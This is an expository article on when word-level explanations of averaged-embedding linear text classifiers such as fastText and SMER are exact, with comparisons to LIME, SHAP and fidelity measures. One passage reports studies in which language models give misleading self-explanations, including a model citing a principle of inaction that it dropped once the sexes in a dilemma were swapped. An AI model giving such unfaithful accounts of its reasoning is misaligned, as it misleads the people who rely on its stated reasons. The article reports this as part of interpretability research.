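# Faithfulness of self-explanations in linear text models: when word contributions are exact and when they are not

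## Averaged word embeddings, linear scorers and faithful explanations

A text classifier is a program that sorts documents into categories, such as spam and ordinary mail, or research papers that will be cited often and those that will be ignored. One of the simplest designs that works well turns each word into a list of numbers, called a vector, averages the vectors over the document and puts the average into a linear formula. Users often want to know which words led to a classifier's decision, and researchers have devised many methods that assign each word a number for its contribution. These numbers are approximations for most classifiers, but they can be exact for this design because the formula that scores a document can also score a single word. The exactness holds only while the classifier stays this simple, and it covers less than a reader might assume.

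The best-known version of this design is fastText, which Joulin, Grave and colleagues introduced in *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification* (2016). It could train on more than a billion words in under ten minutes on an ordinary processor, and it often matched the deep networks of its day. Developers of language models now use it to filter training text. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes one such filter, DCLM-fastText, which scores each web document by its resemblance to a set of instructions and question-and-answer posts. Only the highest-scoring documents stay in the corpus. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which presents a Turkish model, describes a fastText filter trained on some 480,000 keep-or-discard decisions by a larger classifier. The two classifiers' decisions matched on 94.4% of a new batch, and the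 fastText filter processed about 8,880 documents a second, compared with 96.5 for the larger classifier.

### From four words to a probability

A word embedding is a vector, an ordered list of numbers, that represents a word. Programs learn embeddings from text, and most of them rely on the distributional hypothesis. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) states this hypothesis as the idea that words in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Words that appear in similar contexts therefore end up with similar vectors. An embedding is static if the word has the same vector in every text. *Improving Transfer Learning for Sequence Labeling Tasks* (2025) gives the example of "run", which has one static vector for all its senses. Contextual embeddings, which language models such as BERT produce, change with the surrounding words.

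Suppose a classifier separates favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, and the text is "slow but moving film". This example uses invented embeddings with two coordinates, which are enough to show the arithmetic. Real embeddings often have a hundred or more.

The classifier first looks up the vectors (−1, 0) for "slow", (1, 1) for "but", (3, −1) for "moving" and (2, 2) for "film". It then combines the four vectors into one, a step called pooling. Mean pooling averages each coordinate, which gives (1.25, 0.5). The average doesn't depend on word order, so "film moving but slow" would get the same vector.

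Next comes the linear scorer. It multiplies each coordinate by a fixed weight, adds the products and adds a constant, the intercept. With weights (2, −1) and intercept −1, the score is

−1 + 2 × 1.25 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.

In logistic regression, the standard linear model for yes-or-no outcomes, this score is the logit or log-odds, which is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the category. The logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns a logit z back into a probability, here 0.73. Its curve is steep in the middle and flat at both ends, so going from a logit of 0 to 1 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.73, while going from 4 to 5 raises it only from 0.982 to 0.993. Numbers that add up as logits therefore don't generally add up as probabilities.

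Dvořáčková, Joachimiak and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining word embeddings with perfect fidelity*, used this pipeline on paper abstracts to predict whether each paper would receive more citations than the median. The texts came from CORD-19, a collection of coronavirus research, and the static vectors had 100 coordinates. They first learned the vectors from unlabelled abstracts, then fitted the weights and intercept on papers with citation counts. fastText learns both together, but the trained formula is the same either way.

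### Coordinates that nobody can read

The older way to represent a document is a bag of words, a vector with one coordinate for every word in the dictionary. Each coordinate is 1 if the document contains the word and 0 if it does not, though some versions count occurrences instead. A linear scorer on such a vector needs no separate explanation. If the weight on "moving" is 0.7, adding that word to a review that lacks it raises the logit by 0.7, which about doubles the odds of a favourable verdict.

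Bag-of-words vectors are very long and nearly all zeros, and a model has to learn the weights of "film" and "movie" separately. A word that never occurred in the labelled documents has no usable weight. Embeddings reduce all these problems because similar words have similar vectors, so what a model learns about one word helps it score the others. Dvořáčková and colleagues chose embeddings partly because they wanted scores for new drug and virus names.

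The coordinates of an averaged embedding are hard to interpret. In the review classifier, the first coordinate has weight 2, but we can't say what that coordinate represents. Dorukbaşı and Türker (2026), in *Visibility Graph Representations of Word Embeddings for Text Classification*, note that even the order of the coordinates has no linguistic meaning, since neighbouring coordinates are not neighbouring words.

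Closer study of the coordinates would not help much, because they are not unique. *Optimal Allocation of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints* (2026) gives a short proof that rotating a model's embeddings, and rotating the weights to match, leaves every prediction unchanged. In the example, rotating every word vector and the weights by 90 degrees, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x), changes the document vector from (1.25, 0.5) to (−0.5, 1.25) and the weights from (2, −1) to (1, 2), but the logit is still 1. Any interpretation of the first coordinate would have to change completely, even though the classifier behaves the same. The product of a word's vector with the weights does not change (for "moving" it is 7 before and after), so an explanation in terms of words can at least be based on a stable quantity.

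### A model that scores its own words

Dvořáčková and colleagues build on it directly in their method, SMER (Self-Model Entities Rated). The classifier can score a single word by treating it as a one-word document, and the logit of that document is the word score, λ(w). For "moving" it is −1 + 7 = 6, or a probability of 0.998; for "slow" it is −3, or 0.05. The four word scores in the example average to 1, which is the logit of the whole text. Dvořáčková and colleagues prove that this equality holds in general, as Zolotov and Kung (2017) had in effect done for fastText in *Analysis and Optimization of fastText Linear Text Classifier*.

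Here, a self-explanation is an explanation that the model's own scorer computes. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) instead applies the term to networks designed from the start to generalize linear classifiers. *SELFEXPLAIN* (Rajagopal, Balachandran and colleagues, 2021) applies it to a neural classifier with extra layers that pick out influential phrases.

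The term "self-explanation" now usually refers instead to the reasons a language model writes when asked to justify an answer. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, doubt that these reasons reflect the process that produced the answer. They argue that the model has no access to the computation behind its answer, that asking for reasons may change the answer, and that the model may produce a coherent but misleading rationale. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, are more hopeful. They tested 18 models and found that reading a model's explanation helped other models predict its answers to similar questions, closing between 11% and 37% of the gap to perfect prediction. A model's own explanations also helped more than those of other models that had given the same answer, which they read as a sign of self-knowledge.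 But between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled every predictor. In one dilemma, for instance, GPT-5.2 chose to let four men die rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but chose to swerve when the experimenters swapped the sexes.

Word scores do not depend on who is right about language models, because computing λ("moving") takes only a multiplication and a sum, not introspection. Whether the resulting numbers should be called an explanation remains open.

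### Faithful to the model, convincing to a person

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the way the model reaches its output, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Earlier work had often conflated the two. They worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

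People may work better with an explanation even if it is not faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the content-word highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model decided. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, accordingly treats utility, whether an explanation helps people reach their goal, as a third quality alongside the other two.

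Two of Jacovi and Goldberg's rules apply to word scores. The first is that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model. The second is that a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" must be checked like any other, even when the model scores its own words. Researchers had made this claim about attention weights, the numbers that set how much each word counts in a network, before several studies cast doubt on it.

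They also expect that no explanation will ever be strictly faithful, because an explanation approximates the model and so loses information. They would rather measure faithfulness by degrees. That seems right for large networks, but less obviously so for a linear scorer on averaged vectors, where the word scores come directly from the model's own formula and not from a fitted approximation.

### LIME and SHAP

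The usual alternatives treat the classifier as a black box and estimate each word's effect by changing the text and observing the output. Two methods are the most widely used, and SMER's results mean little unless they are compared with them.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* to explain predictions by the presence or absence of words, even when the model itself works on embeddings. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021) describes the standard software. It takes one document, randomly chooses how many of its distinct words to delete and which ones, and removes every occurrence of them. It does this 5,000 times by default and records the classifier's probability for each shortened text. Then it fits a linear model that predicts those probabilities from the presence or absence of each word, giving more weight to texts that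 have lost few words. This linear model is a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the original near one document, and its coefficients are the explanation. A coefficient of 0.2 on "moving" means roughly that, among the shortened texts, those with the word had a probability 0.2 higher, other words being equal. There is no principled value for how quickly the weights fall off as more words are deleted, and the choice can change the explanation. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's examples, the coefficient of the word "came" changed from negative to positive as they varied this setting.

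*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduces SHAP, which uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Here the players are the words. For each word, SHAP compares the model's output with and without it, for every possible selection of the other words, and takes a weighted average of the differences. In the example, adding "moving" to an empty text (counted as a vector of zeros) raises the logit from −1 to 6, a gain of 7. Adding it to "slow but film" raises the logit from −0.67 to 1, a gain of 1.67. The weighted average over all eight selections is 3.56.

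SHAP's values and a base value always add up to the model's output for the document. The base value is the model's expected output when no features are known. Lundberg and Lee call this additive property local accuracy, and they prove that only one way of assigning values satisfies it along with two other reasonable properties. LIME's coefficients need not add up in this way, because its weighting is a rule of thumb. SHAP requires a lot of computation because the number of subsets of words doubles with each extra word, so software has to sample them. The values also depend on how "absent" is defined. For a linear model, a shortcut calculates each input's value directly from its weight. In an embedding classifier, however, those inputs are coordinates that people can't interpret.

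### What a word's number might promise

A reader who sees "moving: 6" or "moving: 3.56" may interpret the number in several ways. They may assume that the contributions of all the words, plus any stated constant, add up exactly to the model's score for the document. They may assume that a word's number is the same in every document, so that one list covers the whole vocabulary. Or they may take the number as a prediction of the removal effect, the change in the model's score from deleting the word.

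In a linear bag-of-words model, a word's weight is its term in the sum that makes up the logit, is the same for every document, and is exactly how much the logit falls when the word is deleted. When word embeddings are averaged, no single number has all three properties, as a four-word example shows.

| Word | Word score | Word score ÷ 4 | Shapley value | Change in logit if deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
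| slow | −3 | −0.75 | −1.94 | +1.33 |
| but | 0 | 0 | −0.11 | +0.33 |
| moving | 6 | 1.50 | 3.56 | −1.67 |
| film | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |

Each word's score would be the same in any other review, but the scores here add up to 4, while the logit is 1. Dividing each score by the number of words corrects the sum, but makes a word's contribution depend on the length of the text, so "moving" would contribute half as much to a text of eight words. The Shapley values also add up to 1 once the base value of −1 is included. Two quite different sets of contributions are therefore both exact, and we can't choose between them on exactness alone. Neither set predicts the effect of deleting a word, shown in the last column. Every method gives "film" a positive number, but deleting it doesn't change the logit, because its word score equals the average of the other three.

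## The proof that word contributions add up to the document score

In the film review, the four word scores averaged exactly to the logit of the whole text. The same is true of every document. In the proof, A is a document with N words, eⱼ is the vector of its j-th word wⱼ, β is the vector of the scorer's weights, and b is the intercept. The dot product β·e is the sum of the products of matching coordinates.

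| Line | Why it holds |
|---|---|
| λ(A) = b + β·((1/N) Σ eⱼ) | The classifier averages the word vectors and scores the average |
| = b + (1/N) Σ β·eⱼ | A linear scorer gives the same result whether it multiplies before or after adding |
| = (1/N) Σ (b + β·eⱼ) | b equals the average of N copies of b |
| = (1/N) Σ λ(wⱼ) | b + β·eⱼ is the score of a one-word document |

Each word score includes the intercept, but their average includes it only once because the N words have weights of 1/N, which add up to 1. If the classifier summed the word vectors instead, the document score would include the intercept once, while the sum of the word scores would include it N times. The final step also assumes that a word has the same vector alone as in the text, which static embeddings guarantee. A word that occurs three times has three terms in the sum.

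The proof does not depend on what the vectors mean. *Restricted Isometry Property under High Correlations* (2019) describes an earlier result about embeddings made of random +1s and −1s. A linear classifier trained on these embeddings does about as well as one trained on the much longer vectors of word and word-combination counts that they compress. The word scores of such a classifier would also average exactly to the document score, so exactness is not evidence that the embeddings capture anything about language.

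Zolotov and Kung concluded from the same algebra that a list of word scores can replace the model. Once we have multiplied every word vector by the weights, we can discard the vectors, and for two classes we need to keep only one number per word.

### What SMER's three propositions rest on

Dvořáčková and colleagues call the equality Proposition 1, the linearity of logits. It holds only if the model uses mean pooling and a linear scorer. It also holds for groups of words, so a document's score is the average of its sentences' scores, weighted by sentence length.

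The proposition implies that the score of a two-word text is the average of its two word scores, so the top pair always consists of the two top words. Scoring pairs therefore cannot reveal which connections between words predict citations, although the paper proposes it for that purpose. A phrase such as "spike protein" could have a score of its own only if the embedding had a separate vector for the phrase.

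Under Proposition 2, order preservation, words rank in the same order by logit as by probability. This requires only that the logistic function is strictly increasing, not pooling or linearity, so it would hold for any classifier that ends in such a function. Dvořáčková and colleagues can therefore print word scores as probabilities between 0 and 1 without changing the ranking, although these probabilities don't average to the document's probability.

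By Proposition 3, replacing a word with a higher-scoring one raises the document's score. Since the new word has a higher probability, its logit is also higher, say by Δ. By Proposition 1, the document's logit then rises by Δ/N, so its probability rises too. The other words must keep their vectors and the text must keep its length, so the proposition doesn't cover deletion. The rise can be tiny in a long text. Swapping a word whose logit is −1 for one whose logit is 3 adds 1 to the logit of a four-word text, but only 0.02 to that of a 200-word abstract.

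### Three exact ways to split one score

Suppose a document's four words score 4, 2, 1 and −1, and each score includes an intercept of 0.5. The scores add up to 6, and the document's logit is their average, 1.5. To divide this 1.5 among the words, we have to decide what to do with the intercept.

We can keep the intercept separate from the word contributions. Without it, the words score 3.5, 1.5, 0.5 and −1.5. A quarter of each score gives contributions that add up to 1, and adding the intercept of 0.5 gives the logit of 1.5. We can also spread the intercept over the words by including it in each word's score before taking a quarter, which leaves no separate constant. Or we can compare each word with an average word. If an average word's score, including the intercept, is 1.2, then a text of average words has a logit of 1.2, and each actual word contributes a quarter of its score minus 1.2.

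| | Word score | Intercept kept apart | Intercept spread over words | Compared with an average word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First word | 4 | 0.875 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Second word | 2 | 0.375 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Third word | 1 | 0.125 | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| Fourth word | −1 | −0.375 | −0.25 | −0.55 |
| Constant | | 0.5 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Total | | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

All three columns use the same classifier and document. The third word counts against the category when it is compared with the average word, but in favour of it in the other two columns.

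All three columns come from one formula. Choose any number r as the baseline score and give each word the contribution

(λ(wⱼ) − r)/N.

For any value of r, these contributions plus r add up to λ(A), because subtracting r/N from each of the N contributions removes r in total, which cancels the r added back. Keeping the intercept separate means setting r = b, the score of a vector of zeros. Spreading it across the words means setting r = 0, the logit at which the two classes are equally likely.

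The gaps between words do not depend on r. In every column, the first word contributes 0.75 more than the third, and the four words keep the same order. The ranking and the gaps are therefore properties of the classifier, but a word's sign depends partly on the convention chosen for r. This choice hardly matters for words with extreme scores, since the first and fourth words keep their signs under all three conventions. It can change the signs of the many words in the middle, and therefore their colours in a display that marks words green or red by sign.

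### Choosing a baseline

Every method whose contributions add up to a score allows a choice of constant, or reference value. *The Explanation Game* (2019) gives two usual choices: the model's average output, as in SHAP, or its output for a neutral input such as an empty string. An empty text has no average vector, so a programmer has to choose one. If that vector is all zeros, the reference value is the intercept.

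No choice of baseline is obviously right. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tabular data rarely have a neutral reference point, and that choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally shift the attributions. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite work on a popular method for neural networks in which switching from a zero baseline to a mean baseline could reverse the signs of most features' attributions for the same input. They consider dependence on the baseline a failure only if researchers leave the baseline unstated or present their attribution as the canonical one.

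The right baseline therefore depends on the question. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give the example of a person refused a bank loan. If the baseline has the same age as the applicant, none of the refusal is attributed to age, so the explanation covers only what the applicant could change. For the citation classifier, an author revising an abstract would probably want to know how each word compares with a typical word in the field, so the average-word baseline is sensible. Someone asking why the classifier labelled the paper "highly cited" may prefer r = 0, the point where the decision flips.

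*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that several methods devised for neural networks, including gradient times input and DeepLIFT, all give an input's coefficient times its value when applied to a linear model. If the inputs are the words' shares of the text and b is the constant, these methods all return 0.875, 0.375, 0.125 and −0.375. They agree because they all measure from zero, so their agreement is not independent support for using zero as the baseline.

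*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) treats a linear model's coefficient as a natural global attribution and the coefficient times the input as a natural local one. Here the global attribution is λ(w) and the local attribution is (λ(w) − r)/N.

### SHAP and naive Bayes

For a linear model with independent inputs, Lundberg and Lee's formula gives an input with weight w and value x a SHAP value of w(x − E[x]), where E[x] is the input's average. Their corollary uses the intercept as the constant term, but then the constant and the SHAP values don't generally add up to the model's output. The constant has to be the model's mean output, which is the base value in their general definition.

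To apply the formula to words, we can treat each position in the text as an input and replace each absent word with the average word. The text then keeps its length, and a word has the same effect whichever other words are present. Its Shapley value is (λ(wⱼ) − 1.2)/4, which gives the last column of the table.

The film review gave a different result because removing words there shortened the text. "Moving" had a Shapley value of 3.56, far more than a quarter of its score. If vectors of zeros had replaced the absent words, the value would have been (6 + 1)/4 = 1.75. Both figures use the same game theory rule and differ only in what "absent" means. Sundararajan and Najmi make the general point that, despite the uniqueness theorem researchers cite for Shapley values, there are many ways to apply them to a model, and these give very different results.

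Lemaire and Clérot (2026), in *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values*, found a similar relation in another additive classifier, weighted naive Bayes. For each input variable, this classifier compares how probable the observed value is in one class and in the other. It takes the logarithm of the ratio, multiplies it by the variable's weight and adds up the results. Each term is thus a contribution to the log-odds. Lemaire and Clérot prove that a variable's Shapley value equals this contribution minus its average over a reference population:

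Shapley value = log-odds contribution − average log-odds contribution.

The average is the same for every individual. Switching between the two kinds of explanation therefore shifts everyone's numbers by the same amounts and leaves the distances between individuals unchanged. Similarly, changing r from 0 to 1.2 in the averaging classifier subtracts 0.3 from every contribution in a four-word text. In an eight-word text it subtracts 0.15, so the parallel is exact only among texts of equal length.

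Naive Bayes has a separate average for each variable, so subtracting the averages can change the order of the variables within one explanation. For example, contributions of 1.0 and 0.8 with averages of 0.5 and 0.1 become 0.5 and 0.7. Sundararajan and Najmi give a simpler example, the model x + y, where each input can be only 1 or 2. If x is 2 in 90% of the data and y is 2 in 10%, SHAP assigns 0.1 to x and 0.9 to y when both inputs are 2, although the model treats them identically. The averaging classifier avoids this problem when the same average word stands in for every position, because all the contributions then shift by the same amount.

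### A bag-of-words model with tied coefficients

The proof has another reading. Describe a document by the share of its words that each dictionary word makes up, so that in a four-word text without repeats four entries are 1/4 and all others are 0. Call this vector f, and let E be the embedding matrix, with one row per dictionary word. Averaging the word vectors is then the same as computing Eᵀf, and the logit is

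b + β·(Eᵀf) = b + (Eβ)·f.

The right-hand side is an ordinary linear bag-of-words model, except that it uses shares of the text instead of zeros and ones. Its coefficient vector is Eβ, the embedding matrix times the weights, so the coefficients can't vary freely. A dictionary of 50,000 words would normally need 50,000 coefficients, but with 100-coordinate embeddings, training sets only 100 weights and an intercept, and the embeddings determine the rest.

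In the film review, the vector of "film", (2, 2), is twice that of "but", (1, 1), so "film" has twice the coefficient of "but" whatever weights training finds. In general, the coefficients of two words can differ by at most the length of β times the distance between their vectors. Words with nearby vectors get similar coefficients, which helps if they have similar effects on the outcome. If two words have nearly the same vector but opposite effects, the classifier can separate them only with very large weights, which would disturb the scores of other words.

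Here too, word contributions depend on the choice of baseline. The shares in f always add up to 1, so we can subtract r from every word's full score and use r as the intercept without changing any prediction. If we apply SHAP's linear formula to the shares, even absent words contribute. For example, with full word scores as coefficients, a word that scores 4 and makes up 1% of typical text contributes −0.04 to every text that lacks it.

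Joulin and colleagues similarly described fastText as a linear model with a rank constraint, meaning that its large table of coefficients is the product of two thinner ones. Ordinary linear classifiers share no parameters among words or classes, and Joulin and colleagues suspected that this hurts performance when some classes have few examples. The constraint can also reduce accuracy. When they trained fastText to choose among 312,116 tags for captioned images, its first choice was right for 31.2% of the test items with 50-coordinate vectors and 41.1% with 200-coordinate vectors.

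With only two classes and ten coordinates, fastText's coefficients are not tied, because training adjusts the word vectors and can give each word any score. SMER's classifier keeps its ready-made vectors fixed, which is also why it can score words that never occurred in the labelled papers. In one experiment, Dvořáčková and colleagues learned vectors from 414,174 papers published between 2019 and 2022, but fitted the classifier's weights on only 6,964 papers from 2019 and 2020. A Covid-19 drug that they spell "nirmatrevil" first appeared in a paper from 2022, and the classifier gave it a score of 0.99. In fastText, a new word keeps the arbitrary vector it started with unless someone supplies ready-made vectors.

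The 0.99 is exactly the classifier's output for that word, but all the evidence for it comes from other words. The score is effectively a guess that papers about the new drug will fare like papers whose words have similar vectors.

### Changes that keep the sum exact

Few people use plain averages of raw vectors. They first weight the words, rescale the coordinates or remove something from the vectors. The proof still holds after many of these changes, as long as the classifier applies the same fixed formula to every vector, multiplying by constants and adding constants. Averaging before or after applying the formula then gives the same result.

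Word contributions still add up to the document score when the words have fixed weights. If a developer gives rare words more weight than common ones and divides by the total weight, the document's logit is the weighted average of the word scores. In the four-word example, if the last word counts three times as much as the others, the logit is (4 + 2 + 1 − 3)/6 = 0.67. Zolotov and Kung note that their analysis holds for any linear combination of word vectors. If the weights don't add up to 1, a classifier's intercept has to be kept separate from the word scores. When the network computes the weights from the text, a word's contribution depends on its neighbours, and the word scores alone no longer determine the result.

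Standardising means subtracting from each coordinate its mean over the documents and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose two words have the values 1 and 5 on some coordinate, so a document containing just those two words has their average, 3. With a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, standardising changes the word values to −2 and 6 and the document value to 2, which is still their average. The word vectors must be standardised with the same constants as the documents. If we standardise the documents but score the raw word vectors, or standardise the words by their own mean and standard deviation, the word scores won't average to the document score.

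Subtracting a mean vector m from every word vector is a routine preprocessing step. If the intercept rises by β·m to compensate, every prediction and every word score stays the same, but contributions that exclude the intercept change. In the four-word example, if m is the average word vector, the intercept rises from 0.5 to 1.2 and the third word's contribution changes sign, falling from 0.125 to −0.05.

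Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, showed the same effect in image classifiers. They compared a network that recognises handwritten digits with a second network that received the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel value. They adjusted the second network's first-layer intercepts so that both networks gave identical outputs. Gradient times input still produced different heatmaps for the two networks. A method that measures from a baseline image also produced different heatmaps when the baseline was all zeros, but not when it was a black image, because the value for black shifted with the other pixel values. In another test they added a checkered pattern to every image, and the checks appeared in the heatmap of a digit. They conclude that a reliable method should be unaffected by shifts that don't affect the model. The average-word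 baseline meets this requirement for word vectors, since the average shifts with the words. Contributions with the intercept spread over the words also meet it, because the word scores don't change.

Developers sometimes remove a direction from the word vectors, such as one that separates male from female words. For a direction u of length 1, they replace each vector e by e − (u·e)u, which removes the part of e along u. This step is linear, so the sum remains exact, but it changes the classifier unless the weights already ignored that direction, so the word scores have to be recomputed. In the film review, removing the second coordinate changes the score of "moving" from 6 to 5, of "film" from 1 to 3 and of "but" from 0 to 1, while "slow" stays at −3. The new scores average to 1.5, which is also the review's new logit; the old one was 1.

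### More than two classes

With several classes, the scorer has separate weights and a separate intercept for each class, so every word has one score per class. The proof applies to each class separately. The softmax function turns the class logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. The ratio of two classes' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits, so adding the same number to every logit does not change the probabilities.

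Zolotov and Kung prove a stronger version. We can subtract one number from all of a word's class scores, and a different number from all of another word's, without changing any document's probabilities. The two-word text "match vote", with invented scores for three topics, illustrates this.

| | Sport | Politics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| match | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| vote | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Document logit | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
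| match, after subtracting 3 | 0 | −2 | −3 |
| vote, after adding 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| New document logit | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

Both versions give sport a probability of 0.24, politics 0.67 and science 0.09, and in both the word scores average exactly to the logits. But the stronger word for sport is "match" in the first version and "vote" in the second. With these three classes, even the ranking of words within a class is arbitrary, whereas with two classes and a single logit only the signs were.

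Adding the same vector to the weights of every class produces shifts of this kind. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) checked the effect numerically on a random scorer with ten classes and 32 coordinates. In 100 trials that combined such an addition with a change of coordinates, no probability moved by more than about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error. All versions of the weights fit the training data equally well. A ridge penalty, which discourages large weights, selects the version in which each coordinate's weights add up to zero over the classes. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) concludes more generally that single logits, and explanations computed from them, are meaningless on their own.

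Differences between classes don't have this problem. For sport against politics, "match" scores 2 and "vote" scores −4 in both versions, and their average, −1, is the difference between the document's two logits. Setpal and Liu (2026) use this remedy for images in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*. In their networks, each position in the picture contributes to each class, and the contributions add up to the class logits. They prove that adding the same map of numbers to every class's contributions changes neither the probabilities nor the differences between two classes' maps. They also point out that a two-class model with a single logit needs no correction, because that logit already is a comparison between the classes.

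We can also subtract a word's average contribution over all classes instead of choosing a rival class. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) recommends this for the weights, so that an input that affects all classes equally gets a contribution of zero. "Match" then scores 1.67 for sport in both versions of the example. However, the result depends on the set of classes, and a class that is implausible for the document counts as much towards the average as the closest rival.

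A user may want to know why a text is about sport rather than anything else. With softmax, word contributions to that comparison do not add up exactly, because the other classes' probabilities have to be added before taking the logarithm. The log-odds of sport against everything else are −1.13 for the document, but the average for its two words is −1.18. Lemaire and Clérot get additive contributions for one class against the rest in naive Bayes by also assuming that the variables are independent within the merged group of all other classes. For averaged embeddings, a developer can train a separate yes-or-no classifier for each topic. Each classifier then has a single logit that is an exact sum of word contributions, but the topic probabilities may no longer add up to 1.

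## What the fidelity measure checks and what it misses

Dvořáčková and colleagues sum up the equality between word scores and document score as "100% fidelity". They also give a formula. Let f(A) be the classifier's prediction for document A, g(A) the prediction that follows from the explanation, and D a set of evaluation documents. Then

Fidelity = (1/|D|) × Σ 1[g(A) = f(A)],

where |D| is the number of documents and the term in the sum is 1 if the two predictions are the same and 0 if they differ. Fidelity is thus the share of documents on which the explanation and the classifier agree. For SMER, f(A) is the logit of the whole text and g(A) is the average of its word scores.

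### A measure designed for imitations

The formula comes from research on surrogate models, which may or may not agree with the original. In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik built small decision trees, which sort cases by a series of simple questions, to imitate neural networks (*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*). Their program ran the network on as many artificial cases as it needed and grew a tree to reproduce the outputs. They defined fidelity as the percentage of test cases that the tree and the network put in the same class. On four problems, including heart disease and votes in Congress, trees with at most 15 questions reached fidelities between 85.7% and 95.9%.

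Dvořáčková and colleagues cite *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (2017), in which Lakkaraju, Caruana and colleagues computed the same share and called it the "agreement rate". Lakkaraju and colleagues wrote sets of if-then rules to imitate a network that diagnosed depression, and the rules gave the same label as the network for about 85% of people. They also said that other notions of fidelity are possible.

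Fidelity differs from accuracy because a good imitation also copies mistakes. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, points out that when a network misclassifies a case, the extracted rules can match the network or be right, but not both. Craven and Shavlik's results on a DNA problem show this conflict. The network was right on 90.6% of cases and the tree on 87.6%, but they agreed on only 85.7%. With two classes, these figures imply that the tree corrected the network on nearly 6% of cases, and every correction lowered its fidelity. Zhou concludes that rules should be judged by accuracy if they are meant to replace the network, and by fidelity if they are meant to explain it.

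Conversely, in *Faithful to What?* (2025), a linear surrogate closely matched a network that predicted medical insurance costs, with a score of 0.92, but predicted the actual costs less accurately. SMER's word scores likewise average to the logit whether the classifier predicts citations well or badly.

### Why SMER scores 100%

As the proof showed, SMER's g(A) is f(A) with the averaging and the multiplication done in a different order. The 100% fidelity therefore follows from the algebra, and running the formula on real documents only checks the code. That is still useful, because it would catch a program that counts a repeated word twice in the document's average but once in the explanation. The check needs a small tolerance, because rounding can make the two results differ in the last decimal place, and a literal reading of the formula would count that difference as a disagreement.

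The theorem also holds only for logits. In the film review, the word probabilities average to 0.57, not to the document's 0.73.

A defender of SMER could call this the ideal case. LIME's surrogate may behave differently from the classifier, so its fidelity is a concern, but SMER doesn't use a surrogate. SMER's guarantee also covers every possible document, whereas a measured percentage describes only the documents in the test. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) makes this distinction for trees that imitate BERT classifiers. It defines fidelity as the share of examples in a given set on which the tree and classifier agree, and "probabilistic fidelity" as the probability that they agree under a given distribution of examples. A tree learner needs enough examples to make high probabilistic fidelity likely, while SMER's is 1 under every distribution without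 any examples.

A sceptic could object that fidelity provides no evidence about how good SMER's explanations are, because SMER can't fail on this measure. Any exact rewriting of the classifier scores 100%, even a useless one. In the film review, the two coordinates of the averaged vector contribute 2.5 and −0.5, which together with the intercept of −1 give the logit of 1. This explanation has perfect fidelity, though nobody can say what the coordinates mean. An explanation that assigns the whole logit to the first word of every text also has perfect fidelity.

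SMER's lack of approximation error matters, but the proof establishes it without the fidelity percentage. The percentage also can't help anyone choose among exact explanations of the same classifier. A perfect score isn't new either, since Zhou cites several earlier papers that claimed 100% or arbitrarily high fidelity for rules extracted from neural networks.

### Agreement of labels and agreement of scores

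Craven and Shavlik compared labels, which take only a few values. Dvořáčková and colleagues apply the same formula to logits, which makes it much stricter, since a fitted surrogate will almost never match a logit exactly. For their own surrogate, a decision tree trained to reproduce the classifier's probabilities in the manner of *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017), they instead report an R² of 0.89. SMER's 100% and the tree's 0.89 are therefore on different scales. Under the fidelity formula, the tree would probably score close to zero.

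R² measures how closely two sets of scores agree:

R² = 1 − Σ(model's score − surrogate's score)² / Σ(model's score − model's average score)².

The fidelity measure is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for a surrogate that gives every text the model's average score, and negative for anything worse. The following invented example has four documents and two surrogates, and a positive logit means a favourable label.

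| | Model's logit | Surrogate X | Surrogate Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document 1 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Document 2 | 0.5 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| Document 3 | −0.5 | −2.0 | 0.1 |
| Document 4 | −2.0 | −0.5 | −1.9 |
| Same label | | 100% | 50% |
| R² | | −0.06 | 0.91 |
| Exactly the same logit | | 0% | 0% |

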